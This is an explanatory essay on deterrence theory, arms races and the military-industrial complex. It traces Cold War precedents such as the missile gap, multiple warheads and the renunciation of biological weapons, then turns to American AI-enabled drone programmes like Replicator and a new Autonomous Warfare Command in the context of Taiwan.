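# Deterrence, the arms industry and the race to build AI-enabled weapons

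## Arms races, deterrence and the military-industrial complex explained

An arms race is abnormally fast military growth by two or more states, each responding to the other. Deterrence is the attempt to prevent an attack by convincing a possible attacker that it would end up worse off. Governments use both ideas when they defend a new weapon on the grounds that a rival is building one and that having it will keep the peace. They gave these reasons for nuclear missiles during the Cold War and now give them for AI-enabled weapons. These are weapons, or software that directs weapons, that use machine learning to help find, choose or strike targets. Examples include a drone that can follow a vehicle after losing its radio link and a program that sorts surveillance data and proposes what to bomb.

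The reasons may be good, but they also suit the companies that sell the weapons and the officers and politicians who benefit from buying them. It therefore helps to have a way to tell whether a weapon is necessary or just convenient for them. Most of the concepts for doing so come from the study of the two world wars and the Cold War.

### Deterrence by punishment and by denial

Deterrence by punishment means preventing an attack by threatening unacceptable harm in return. The usual example is nuclear missiles aimed at cities. Deterrence by denial means preventing an attack by making it unlikely to succeed, for instance with coastal missiles that could sink an invasion fleet. *Beyond deterrence* (2023), a study of denial strategies, traces the distinction to the American scholar Glenn Snyder, writing in 1961.

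Schaub (2009) explains the difference through expected value. An attacker compares what it expects from attacking with what it expects from holding back. If it values the prize at 100, gives itself a 60 per cent chance of winning it and expects losses of 30 from the war, attacking is worth 60 − 30 = 30, which beats a peace it values at 0. A better defence that cuts the chance of success to 25 per cent lowers the value of attacking to −5, while a threat of retaliation that raises expected losses to 70 lowers it to −10. Either would be enough to make peace the better choice. But the value of peace matters as much as the other numbers, and a government that finds the status quo intolerable may attack despite poor odds.

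Any deterrent threat needs capability (forces that could carry it out), credibility (a rival who believes the state would use them) and a rival who understands the threat. For punishment, credibility is usually the hard part, since retaliating after deterrence has failed may bring the punisher nothing except more destruction. Denial is easier to believe because most states will resist an invader, though a rival may doubt that they have the capability. According to *Traditional Deterrence, Contemporary Insecurity*, a book review in per Concordiam, the defence only has to be good enough to convince a challenger that an attack will fail or bring heavy losses. A highly motivated challenger may attack even when failure is likely, so strategists often add some punishment to denial.

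A rival can also recognize a threat and still misjudge it. The American political scientist Robert Jervis collected cases of this in *Deterrence and Perception* (1982). Japan's leaders knew that a raid on Pearl Harbor would mean war with the United States, but many of them expected the war to stay limited and end in a settlement. When Hitler invaded Poland in 1939, he thought that the British and French would go to war over it, but that they would probably stop fighting after a Polish defeat. In the 1960s the United States threatened North Vietnam with a long and punishing war and worked hard to make the threat credible, but North Vietnam was willing to fight that war rather than give up reunification.

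Counting weapons is a poor way to judge whether they deter attacks. Successful deterrence is also harder to document than failure, because when no attack comes, the weapons may have prevented it or the rival may never have planned one.

### The security dilemma

A security dilemma arises when the steps one state takes to defend itself make another less safe, so that the other arms too. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) compares states with householders, who can deter burglars by putting bars on their windows without threatening anyone else. States have fewer harmless options, because no world authority protects them and much of what defends one country can threaten another.

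Britain needed a navy strong enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy that strong could also cut off German trade and isolate German colonies. When Germany began building a powerful fleet before the First World War, the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, told King Edward VII that German superiority at sea would let the German army conquer Britain, whereas "no naval victory could bring us any nearer to Berlin". Jervis agrees that the German fleet was aimed at Britain, but argues that the British often overlooked how vulnerable Germany already was to their navy.

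Jervis also quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 on whether to extend a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan, in competition with Russia. Its author, W. G. Nicholson, reasoned that Britain would gain a defensive advantage if only it built, and Russia would gain an offensive one if only it built. If both built, Britain would spend a good deal of money and be no better off. On balance he favoured building. The memorandum does not mention the possibility that neither side would build.

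Nicholson most feared being the only one without the railway, and Jervis thinks this kind of fear drives the dilemma more than anything else. A state that could survive being cheated can wait to see what its rival does, but one that a surprise attack could destroy has to be suspicious early. In a crisis, it may also have a first-strike incentive, the advantage a state expects from attacking first instead of waiting.

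*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) applies the argument to military AI. When one state demonstrates a new capability in a smaller war, rivals feel pressure to match it. The paper distinguishes the claim that such wars speed up the arms race from the claim that a faster race makes war between great powers more likely, and does not treat the two as equally well supported. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of dangers from AI, adds that competition gives each side a reason to cut corners on testing and oversight.

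### When arming provokes and when restraint invites attack

In a 1976 book, Jervis weighed the danger that arming could frighten a peaceful rival against the danger that restraint could tempt a hostile one. MIT OpenCourseWare's *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, a handout for a course on American foreign policy, lays out the contrast.

In the spiral model, a state threatens or punishes a rival and expects better behaviour, but the rival, frightened or angry, behaves worse. The state concludes that it was too mild and threatens again, and two countries with only minor differences can end up at war. In the deterrence model, the state's mistake is to make a concession to calm its rival, who takes it for weakness and demands more. When the state finally stands firm, the rival no longer believes it and goes too far.

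The two models imply opposite policies, so the choice between them depends on the rival. Threats are safest against a state that knows it is an aggressor, because it is testing whether anyone has noticed. Concessions are safer with a state that sincerely believes its claims are legitimate, even if nobody else does. Concessions are riskier when the rival is strong or when they would let it take what it could not take before.

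Governments are bad at telling which case they face. The handout gives a psychological explanation: leaders believe that the other side forced them to arm, assume that the other side knows this, and so see its reaction as unprovoked malice. But some spirals do not require this error. Van Evera's *Three Types of Spirals* distinguishes spirals that come from the security dilemma itself, in which a state arms knowing that its measures will threaten the other. Better information would not stop such a race.

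Outsiders also struggle to judge a state's motives. Jervis (2001) points out in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?* that hope of gain and fear of loss can produce the same behaviour. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev wanted missiles in Cuba in 1962 partly to put pressure on West Berlin, which looks offensive. But in Berlin he mainly sought to keep West Germany from getting nuclear weapons and to shore up East Germany, which looks defensive. Jervis directs scholars to the archives for an answer, but archives tend to open long after governments have bought the weapons. Any judgement about a rival's motives for its current AI programmes is therefore provisional.

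### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker, served in an ambulance unit in the First World War and began there to describe the causes of war in mathematics. The arms race model, whose later career Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, reviews, is a pair of equations:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here x and y are the arms levels of two countries, often measured as military spending, and dx/dt and dy/dt are the rates at which those levels change. The constant k is how strongly the first country reacts to the second's arms, and l is how strongly the second reacts to the first's. Martynyuk, Stamov and Stamova (2025), in *Novel estimates of the impact of hostility on the equilibrium stability*, describe k and l as mutual fear. The constants a and b represent what Richardson called fatigue and expense, which is how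 much a country's existing arms discourage it from buying more. The terms g and h are grievances, which would push each country to arm even if its rival had no weapons. Negative values of g and h represent good will.

Spending stops changing when both rates are zero. Solving for that point gives

x = (bg + kh) / (ab − kl) and y = (ah + lg) / (ab − kl).

If ab is greater than kl, fatigue outweighs fear and the race settles at these levels. If kl is greater, each reaction is larger than the last, and two countries with grievances against each other increase their spending without limit.

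If k = l = 0.5, a = b = 1 and g = h = 10, both countries settle at 20. Richardson thought of g as grievance, but it can equally stand for domestic pressure to buy arms, say from manufacturers and the legislators whose constituents they employ. If that pressure raises g alone to 15, the first country would settle at 25 if the second stayed at 20. But the second reacts by moving towards 22.5, the first reacts to that, and the steps shrink until the two settle at about 26.7 and 23.3. The lobby's 5 units of pressure have raised combined spending by 10 units, from 40 to 50, and a third of the increase is in the country where nobody lobbied. The first country's generals will see the rival's increase as proof that they were right to ask for more.

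The same figures can arise without a race. If k and l are zero and g and h are 20, both countries again settle at 20, each for internal reasons alone. Smith calls this an identification problem, and it affects Richardson's own evidence. Richardson took the exponential growth of military spending by the two European alliances between 1908 and 1914 as support for the model. But a military-industrial complex inside each country, or a common response to some third country, could have produced the same curve. The peace researcher Dieter Senghaas went further, arguing from the histories of particular weapons that national armaments policy drives the build-up and that action and reaction explain little of it.

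Smith reports that most surveys find limited statistical evidence of the stable relationships that the equations describe. India and Pakistan came closest, with a fairly steady pattern of action and reaction from 1962 to 1997 that seems to have broken down at about the time both went nuclear.

The model has no budget limit beyond fatigue and does not distinguish between weapons suited to attack and weapons suited to defence. It also leaves out the decision to go to war, and whether arms races end in war is a separate and disputed question. It covers only two countries, and adding a third can change the result. If fatigue is 1 and each country reacts to each rival with a strength of 0.6, any two countries reach stable levels of arms, but three together race without limit. The model also omits delay, although governments see a rival's programme late and take years to respond. *Stability analysis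 of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries* (2026) adds a time lag and a term for propaganda, on the view that Richardson wrote for an age when arms races lasted years.

The model is most useful for distinguishing fear of a rival from domestic pressure in theory, even where researchers cannot separate them in the data. Richardson claimed little more for it, saying that the equations described "what people would do if they did not stop to think".

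### Eisenhower's warning

President Dwight Eisenhower gave the best-known account of the domestic pressure to build arms in his televised farewell address on 17 January 1961, three days before leaving office. Eisenhower, who had commanded Allied forces in Europe in the Second World War, made the case for deterrence, saying that American arms must be mighty and ready so that no aggressor would risk its own destruction. According to the National Archives' transcript, *President Dwight D. Eisenhower's Farewell Address (1961)*, he said the country had no armaments industry until the Second World War, and civilian manufacturers made weapons when needed. By 1961 it had a vast permanent industry, and three and a half million people worked directly in defence. Eisenhower recognised an "imperative need" for this, but warned against "unwarranted influence, whether sought or unsought, by the military-industrial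 complex".

The term "military-industrial complex" refers to the armed forces, arms suppliers and politicians whose shared interests influence what weapons a state buys. Eisenhower warned against its unwarranted influence, "whether sought or unsought", so his warning does not depend on a conspiracy. An officer wants the best equipment, a company wants the next order and a member of Congress wants to keep a factory open, and together they can push purchases past what the threat requires without anyone acting in bad faith. The threat can still be real. Eisenhower believed the Soviet danger was, and expected it to last indefinitely, and a supplier can make money from a weapon that the country badly needs. Opponents of the Vietnam War later used the phrase more broadly, as a charge against universities and the whole economy.

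In less noticed parts of the speech, Eisenhower warned that federal money might come to dominate the nation's scholars and that public policy could become the captive of a "scientific-technological elite". He also called disarmament "a continuing imperative" and said he was disappointed by how little his administration had achieved towards it. In a 1978 article, Jervis offered a reason such efforts stall: even states content with the status quo will find it especially hard to cooperate where a military-industrial complex makes arms attractive in themselves.

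### Autonomous weapons, targeting software and normalisation

People often use "AI weapons" to mean either autonomous weapons or targeting software. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Targeting software, which armed forces also call a decision-support system, proposes or ranks targets for people to approve. *The AI Risk Spectrum* discusses Lavender, an Israeli system that marks individuals as possible targets, alongside autonomous weapons. If officers must still approve each strike, Lavender is targeting software. But an officer who approves a long list in a hurry may add very little to the decision. This is why there are demands for human control, which requires that a person with enough time and information decide on the use of force. Governments and campaigners dispute exactly what this requirement should include.

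Either sort of system can become ordinary. Normalisation is the process by which a weapon once treated as exceptional becomes routine in budgets, doctrine, contracts, law and public speech. Critics use the word loosely, but anyone can check for it by looking for four signs:

- The weapon has a permanent budget line, where it once depended on experimental or emergency money.
- A military command exists to use it, or published doctrine explains how.
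- Contracts provide for regular supply and broad use, without the limits of a trial.
- No treaty or statute forbids it.

A weapon can show all four signs and still be sensible to own, as rifles do. The signs measure how much a government would have to undo to give the weapon up.

### Four questions for each case

*What threat did the government name, and was it real?* The deterrence model assumes a real aggressor, but a mistaken estimate of the threat can drive an arms race spiral. It matters both what officials believed when they bought the weapon and what investigators later found, and the two can differ.

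*Who gained from the answer?* Gains include contracts, budgets, promotions and votes. Those who gained had a reason to overstate the threat, but the weapon may still have been necessary.

The best evidence that a weapon deterred an attack is that a rival had the means and a motive to attack, knew about the weapon and held back because of it. Such evidence is rare. An attack that went ahead is easier to see, but it counts against the weapon only if the weapon was supposed to prevent that kind of attack.

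*Was restraint tried?* A government may have proposed limits that others refused, or reached an agreement that failed or held. It may also have left restraint off its list of options, as Nicholson did in 1903.

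## Cold War precedents: the missile gap, multiple warheads and biological weapons

Historians can ask these four questions about three Cold War decisions because most of the American records, and some of the Soviet ones, are now open. The United States enlarged its missile force partly to close a gap that did not exist. It then put several warheads on each missile to get past defences that a treaty soon limited. In 1969 it gave up biological weapons, while the Soviet Union secretly went on making them.

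### The missile gap, 1957–1961

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced a successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it launched the first satellite, Sputnik. The following summer Allen Dulles, the director of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), told Senator Stuart Symington that the Soviet Union would have ten operational ICBMs in 1959 and 500 two or three years later. The United States planned to have 24 by 1960 and 120 to 130 by 1962.

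Symington thought Dulles's figures were too low. He returned on 6 August 1958 with Thomas Lanphier, and they gave Dulles much higher figures. In *Letter From Senator Symington to Eisenhower*, Symington put the number of long-range Soviet tests at 55 to 80, while the CIA counted six. He did not mention Lanphier's employer, but *Time* identified Lanphier as a vice president of Convair, which made the Atlas, America's first ICBM.

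The public saw more exaggerated numbers. The columnist Joseph Alsop predicted that in 1961 the Soviet Union would have 1,000 ICBMs and the United States 70, according to *The Growing Missile Gap*, an article in the CIA's files. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged such predictions by announcing in February 1959 that his country was mass-producing the missiles, and CIA analysts accepted the claim as fact. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* quotes his answer when his son asked him at the time why he was exaggerating. Khrushchev said the number of missiles mattered less than "that Americans believed in our power".

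Parkinson and Potter, in *Closing the Missile Gap*, a CIA history released in 2011, compare the official forecast of February 1960 with the number of launchers the Soviet Union turned out to have:

| Date | Actual Soviet launchers | Forecast, most agencies | Forecast, Air Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

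The missile gap favoured the United States. *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy*, written in September 1961, lists 42 American ICBMs for mid-1961 and planned totals of 126 for mid-1962 and 363 for mid-1963.

The forecasters knew that the Soviet Union kept testing its first ICBM and assumed that it would deploy the missile widely, but they had no photographs of launch sites to check this against. In the spring of 1960 a working group reviewed about 95 suspected sites and confirmed one, the test range. CIA analysts asked American contractors what a large missile programme involves and concluded that a force of 500 would need up to half a million construction workers, whose activity should have been hard to hide. The Air Force concluded instead that the spies were missing the evidence. That August it predicted 700 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1963, while the CIA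 director favoured 400 and the Army and Navy 200. Parkinson and Potter observe that the services' dissents supported their own short-term interests. The Air Force flew the bombers and owned the ICBMs, and the Army and Navy competed with it for money.

The dispute also damaged diplomacy. On 1 May 1960 the Soviet Union shot down a U-2 spy plane that the CIA had sent to photograph suspected missile sites, and a summit meeting in Paris collapsed two weeks later. Satellites then took over the work at less risk. They returned their first usable photographs in August 1960, and by the following summer analysts could see three ICBM complexes under construction. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and the British, told them the gap was a hoax. In *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61, September 21* (1961), which the State Department later published, the agencies cut their figure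 to between 10 and 25 launchers. They explained that the first Soviet ICBM was too cumbersome to deploy in numbers and that Moscow was waiting for a smaller one. They now expected 75 to 125 launchers by mid-1963, a range that includes the true figure of 91. The Air Force still expected about 250.

Several groups gained from the alarm. Time's *Atlas at the Gap* describes a proposal before the Air Force staff to bridge the gap with 200 more Atlas missiles for about $2.5 billion. Kennedy used the gap in his 1960 campaign and said on television that October that the Soviet Union would be ahead in missiles in the early 1960s. Day, in *Of myths and missiles*, rejects the common story that officials kept Kennedy uninformed until he took office, though the estimates they gave out were still far too high. President Eisenhower privately suspected missile makers of stirring up demand, and he voiced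 this suspicion publicly, in more general terms, in his farewell address.

But self-interest explains only part of the error. The CIA was not selling missiles, yet the forecast it supported for mid-1961 was at least 35 times too high. The agency conceded in its 1968 *Talking Paper on Intelligence Aspects of the "Missile Gap"* that the estimates were gross overestimates, while its *What was the Missile Gap?* calls them "reasonable, although erroneous". Self-interest shows more clearly in how far the Air Force's estimates exceeded everyone else's, and in how long the Air Force stood by them after the photographs had arrived.

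The American strategist Albert Wohlstetter objected to drawing a general lesson from the missile gap. Wohlstetter (1974) pointed out that the United States went on to underestimate Soviet missile deployments for much longer than the roughly three years in which it had expected a gap. He also argued that American spending on strategic forces had fallen steeply since its peak of 1956–1961, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that American exaggeration drove the race. His point about the estimates is fair, since a government that learned from 1961 to discount every warning would have been wrong about the Soviet build-up that followed.

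### What the United States built anyway

The discovery that the gap did not exist slowed the American programme but did not reverse it. In September 1961 McNamara recommended 1,887 land-based and submarine missiles by 1967, while the Air Force and Navy wanted 3,569. His staff calculated that, in the middle case for 1965, either force could destroy 80 per cent of Soviet urban industry after a Soviet first strike. The larger force would raise the expected destruction of unprotected missile sites from 45 to 88 per cent, but McNamara judged that this was not worth about $10 billion over five years. He also rejected a force able to disarm the Soviet Union in a first strike, because it was almost certainly impossible and because Moscow would find the attempt intolerable and might start an arms race.

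Some of Kennedy's advisers thought that even McNamara's numbers were too high. A paper for the president catalogued as *Memorandum from Gen. Taylor to President Kennedy, November 13* reports that most of the officials who had reviewed the plan thought it exceeded what they could justify "on purely military grounds". They wondered why the country needed 41 missile submarines to threaten 200 Soviet cities when the 29 already on order could threaten about 150. They also worried that the plan might lead Moscow to build more, and that a public used to growing missile forces would see any slowdown as weakness.

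In an October 1963 analysis that the State Department later published, the White House adviser Carl Kaysen found little military difference between 950 Minuteman ICBMs and 1,200. Two months later the budget director, Kermit Gordon, proposed deferring any beyond 950. In *Memorandum from Gordon to President Johnson, December 9*, he listed the arguments against doing so, including that McNamara's figure was already a substantial cut from what the Air Force wanted and that the other military chiefs had agreed to it. The force eventually levelled off at 1,000 Minuteman missiles and 41 submarines. That total was partly a bargain between the services and their civilian leaders, in which the Air Force had started with inflated estimates of the threat.

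Whether these missiles deterred anything depends on how one reads the Cuban crisis. In October 1961 the Kennedy administration announced that the United States was far ahead of the Soviet Union. A year later Khrushchev put medium-range missiles in Cuba, and many historians think he did so partly to make up for the ICBMs he lacked. He then withdrew them under American pressure. American superiority may have helped both to cause the crisis and to end it.

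### Missiles with several independently aimed warheads

By the mid-1960s the Soviet Union was building interceptors around Moscow to shoot down incoming warheads. The simplest answer was to send more warheads than the interceptors could stop, and in 1961 McNamara had already listed multiple warheads among the possible ways to get past missile defences. The Polaris A-3 submarine missile, which entered service in 1964, scattered three warheads around a single target. Engineers then developed a final stage, called a bus, that releases one warhead, changes speed and direction, and releases the next, so that each warhead can hit a different target. A warhead carried this way is called a multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle, or MIRV.

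The Moscow defences were real, though small. American officials also worried about a much larger network near Tallinn, which turned out to be for shooting down aircraft. In May 1972, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited each country to two defended areas with 100 interceptors in each, and a 1974 protocol reduced this to one area.

By then the United States had deployed its first MIRVs, on the Minuteman III in 1970 and the Poseidon submarine missile in 1971. It kept deploying them after the treaty removed the main public argument for doing so. Officials said the Soviet Union might abandon the treaty and build defences quickly. Air Force planners had also wanted MIRVs from the start so they could hit more targets. An agreement signed alongside the treaty froze the number of missile launchers but did not limit warheads, so adding warheads was the obvious way to keep expanding the arsenal.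 The 550 Minuteman IIIs carried 1,650 warheads, and the 496 Poseidons carried about 5,000.

Almost everyone in Washington had something to gain from multiple warheads. McNamara could refuse requests for more missiles, the services could cover more targets with the missiles they had, and Boeing and Lockheed, which built the Minuteman and the Poseidon, could sell new versions.

The two governments discussed a ban on MIRVs. In 1970 the United States offered to prohibit testing and deployment, but with inspections on Soviet soil, which Moscow had always refused. The Soviet Union offered to prohibit production and deployment but allow testing, which would have let it catch up with American designs. Each side was almost certain to reject the other's proposal. The Soviet Union tested its own MIRVs in 1973 and began deploying them soon after. Its missiles were bigger than the American ones and could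 carry more warheads, up to ten on the SS-18.

This gave both sides a stronger first-strike incentive. Suppose a missile carries n warheads, the attacker aims m of them at each enemy silo, and each has a probability p of destroying it. On average, one attacking missile then destroys

(n/m) × [1 − (1 − p)^m]

enemy missiles. With two warheads aimed at each silo and a 70 per cent chance of success for each, a single-warhead missile destroys 0.455 of an enemy missile. An attacker with 1,000 of them facing 1,000 silos would use up its whole force and leave its victim with about 545. With ten warheads per missile the result is 4.55. The attacker can then cover all 1,000 silos with 200 missiles, destroy about 910 of them and still have 800 missiles to the victim's 90. At these odds even three warheads bring the figure above one. Each side has more to gain by firing first and more to lose by waiting.

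The example leaves out submarines, which neither side could reliably find, and the possibility that the victim would launch before the warheads arrived. Both are good reasons to think a real first strike would have been suicidal, but fear of one still shaped policy. In the late 1970s American critics warned that Soviet MIRVs could wipe out the Minuteman force, and the Pentagon's response included the MX, a new missile with ten warheads. Henry Kissinger, who had been Nixon's national security adviser when deployment began, said in 1974 that he wished he had "thought through the implications of a MIRVed world more thoughtfully".

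Supporters of the decision reply that the Soviet Union was working on similar technology and would probably have deployed it anyway. They also argue that MIRVs helped bring about the 1972 treaty by convincing Moscow that defences were hopeless. This second argument is plausible, but it would have been a reason to trade MIRVs away once the treaty was signed. The United States and Russia agreed in 1993 to ban land-based MIRVs, but the agreement never came into force. The United States finished reducing its Minuteman IIIs to one warhead each in 2014, more than forty years after it began deploying them.

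### The renunciation of biological weapons

The United States had been developing biological weapons since the Second World War, and by the late 1960s it had stocks of several agents, including anthrax. Trials on animals in the Pacific suggested that an aerosol could infect people over a very wide area. On 25 November 1969, after a review, President Richard Nixon renounced these weapons, ordered the destruction of the stocks and confined research to defence. He did not make this conditional on anything the Soviet Union did.

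The case for giving up biological weapons was largely military. They act slowly and can spread unpredictably, and the United States could already answer an attack with nuclear weapons. Nixon reportedly told his speechwriter William Safire that if anyone used germs against Americans, "we'll nuke 'em". The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson and others added that germs are much cheaper than nuclear weapons, so a rich nuclear power only loses by showing poorer states how well they work. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep the ability to retaliate in kind, but they had few allies. The programme was small by Pentagon standards, and no large industry depended on it.

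The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972. It prohibits states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but provides no inspectors. A government that suspects a violation can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its biological weapons programme. From the early 1970s it built up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that came to employ tens of thousands of people and worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged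 the programme in 1992.

American officials suspected Soviet cheating on the Biological Weapons Convention from about 1980 and knew of it a decade later, but no administration resumed making biological weapons. This is strong evidence that the United States judged itself at least as safe without them. An American stock of anthrax would have added little to the threat of nuclear retaliation, and it would not have protected anyone from Soviet smallpox. The example supports unilateral restraint where a state has another way to deter the same attack, so it is weaker support for restraint by a state without nuclear weapons.

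American restraint also did not persuade the Soviet Union to follow. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who left for the United States in 1992, later wrote that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon's announcement. Without inspections, the United States could not prove that it had stopped, or establish that the Soviet Union had not. The missile defence treaty was easier to verify because satellites can photograph interceptor sites and large radars, whereas a vaccine factory can look much like one that makes anthrax. Defenders of the biological weapons convention credit it with making the weapons disreputable, which may have kept other states from trying to build them. But it gave no reliable warning of the largest violation, which was committed by the Soviet Union, one of the three governments responsible for looking after the convention.

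### Do arms races lead to war?

Three episodes cannot show whether arms races generally make war more likely, so political scientists have looked for a pattern across many disputes. Michael Wallace began the modern argument with *Arms Races and Escalation* (1979), which examined 99 serious disputes between major powers. He estimated how fast each country's military spending was growing beforehand and multiplied the two rates, intending a high score to mean rapid growth on both sides. Of the 28 disputes that followed an arms race, 23 became wars, compared with three of the other 71.

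Paul Diehl's *Arms Races and Escalation: A Closer Look* (1983) could not reproduce Wallace's result, and criticised both his index and his coding of the cases. The index multiplied two countries' growth rates, so it could give a high score when only one of them was arming quickly. Wallace had also split the world wars into many pairs of countries and counted each pair as a separate case, which made two very large wars look like a lot of independent evidence. In Diehl's recoding, three of the 13 disputes with an arms race ended in war, as did nine of the 73 without one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

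Miller (2025) discusses these results alongside a 1997 study by Susan Sample, who tried several measures and sets of disputes, and adds his own test. Following earlier work, he looked at 2,324 confrontations between strategic rivals, which are countries that regard each other as lasting competitors and threats, and checked whether both sides had been building up their forces beforehand. He counted a confrontation as a war if it killed at least 1,000 people, and he describes his measure of build-ups as provisional.

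| Study | Wars after an arms race | Wars without one | Ratio of the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) | 19 |
| Diehl | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) | 1.9 |
| Sample | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) | 3.2 |
| Miller | 20 of 95 (21%) | 180 of 2,229 (8%) | 2.6 |

Wallace's result looks like an outlier, but Sample and Miller both find that disputes after an arms race became wars two or three times as often as other disputes, a difference too large to put down to chance. Still, about three quarters of the arms races in their data did not end in war, and most of the wars had no arms race before them. Miller points out that showing Wallace had exaggerated, as critics did, does not establish that arming keeps the peace.

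It is much harder to show that the arms races caused the wars. Two countries that claim the same province may arm because they expect to fight over it, and then fight. The dispute would explain both the weapons and the war. Crescenzi and Diehl (1998), in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, asked researchers to establish whether the link is direct, indirect or spurious before arguing further about its size. These studies may also miss some successes of deterrence. They include only cases in which a dispute or confrontation began, so they leave out cases in which a build-up frightened a rival out of starting one.

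There is a theoretical case for arming too. Michael Intriligator and Dagobert Brito used a mathematical model to argue that some arms races lead to peace and some disarmament leads to war. Two countries with very few missiles may each hope to destroy the other's, but they lose that hope if both have large, well-protected forces. *Arms Races and War Initiation* objects that this conclusion depends on questionable assumptions about when a government would launch a nuclear attack and what a nuclear war would be like. The MIRV example shows why such assumptions matter, since adding warheads to existing missiles can make a first strike more attractive, even though adding missiles in protected silos can make it less so.

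### Peace between the superpowers

Defenders of deterrence reply that the United States and the Soviet Union never fought each other. The two countries were hostile for more than forty years and had crises over Berlin and Cuba that might have led to war in an earlier age. Many historians think that nuclear weapons made both governments more careful. The records of the Cuban crisis support this view, because they show that Kennedy and Khrushchev were both afraid of losing control.

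However, one long peace is weak evidence of how dangerous the period was. If the chance of war had been 2 per cent every year, the superpowers would still have had about a 41 per cent chance of avoiding war for 44 years. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* attributes the outcome to the superpowers managing, at times only barely, a risk that stayed high throughout. It points to direct communication between them, having hours to make decisions, and a shared understanding of what might cause nuclear war. Other explanations include the memory of the Second World War and the superpowers' lack of interest in each other's territory.

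Even if nuclear weapons deserve most of the credit for preventing war between the superpowers, it is hard to credit any particular missile. The superpowers had avoided war before either had an ICBM, and they avoided it for another decade before the first MIRV entered service. Each new weapon joined an arsenal that could already destroy the other country. Crediting the last 50 Minuteman missiles with keeping the peace would require showing that 1,000 missiles would have deterred a Soviet leader when 950 would not.

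## American and Chinese military drones and the defence of Taiwan

Taiwan is a self-governing democracy of about 23 million people, about 130 kilometres from mainland China at the narrowest point of the Taiwan Strait. China claims the island and refuses to rule out taking it by force. The United States sells Taiwan weapons but has left open whether it would fight to defend the island. Since 2023 the Pentagon has argued that large numbers of cheap drones could help defeat a Chinese invasion, or persuade China not to attempt one. China is also building drones and military AI.

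American and Chinese drones are harder to count than the missiles of the Cold War. The argument over the missile gap ended after satellites photographed the launch sites, but thousands of drones fit in a warehouse, and a photograph cannot show how much a drone can do without its pilot. Many drones in both countries still need a person to fly them or pick the target. They become AI-enabled weapons only when machine learning takes over part of that work, and published budgets seldom show which drones use machine learning in this way.

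### Replicator

Kathleen Hicks, then the deputy defence secretary, announced a programme called Replicator on 28 August 2023. It was to field thousands of uncrewed aircraft, boats and other systems by August 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2025), a briefing for Congress, the first of these were to be "attritable", meaning cheap enough for commanders to accept losing many of them. Hicks said that China's biggest advantage was mass: more ships, more missiles and more people. "We'll counter the PLA's mass with mass of our own," she said, referring to the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces.

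In 2024 the Pentagon counted more than 370 ships and submarines in the Chinese navy, while the American navy had fewer than 300. China's intentions towards Taiwan are less certain. American officials have said that China's leader, Xi Jinping, told the PLA to be capable of taking the island by 2027. But in March 2026 the American intelligence agencies judged that China did not currently plan to invade in 2027 and had no fixed timetable. Military planners can still sensibly prepare for an invasion even if China has not decided to launch one.

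Replicator missed its target. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026) cites a former defence official who said only hundreds of systems were in the field by summer 2025. Officials had been more optimistic in public. Responsible Statecraft, an online magazine that favours military restraint, reported that Hicks declared the programme on track in August 2024 and that Pete Hegseth, the current defence secretary, told Congress in June 2025 that it had made "enormous strides". Officials quoted by MeriTalk, a trade publication, said thousands more drones were on contract.

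The Pentagon keeps the exact number secret. Supporters told The Washington Times (2025) that the number mattered less than Replicator's lasting change to how the Pentagon buys drones. That may be true, but Hicks promised a different achievement, and the secrecy makes it hard to check either one. DefenseScoop (2025) quoted a congressional report's warning that the lack of information, even in classified form, could raise doubts about whether the Pentagon had properly analysed the drones' capabilities and costs.

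China did not attack Taiwan while Replicator was running. A few hundred drones are unlikely to explain that.

### A new group and a new command

In late 2025 the Pentagon told The Washington Times that it had moved all of Replicator to a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, under U.S. Special Operations Command. Work on shooting down hostile drones went to a separate task force.

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced something much larger, an Autonomous Warfare Command led by a four-star officer. It is to have powers like those of the Army or Navy, which buy their own equipment and train their own people (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). Each service will also create its own component of the command (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command*). The Senate Armed Services Committee's defence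 bill in June had already included a similar proposal (Novelly, 2026, *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command*).

Hegseth gave the job of preparing the command to a team called Project Agincourt, after the battle of 1415 in which English archers beat a larger French army. Its leaders are Owen West, a former Marine and Goldman Sachs energy trader, and Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL. They set out their deadlines in a memo of 30 November, which DefenseScoop obtained. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, lists them:

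- By 4 December 2026, send guidance to the forces and direct the services on career fields for robotics.
- By 31 December, consult Congress about the command's powers.
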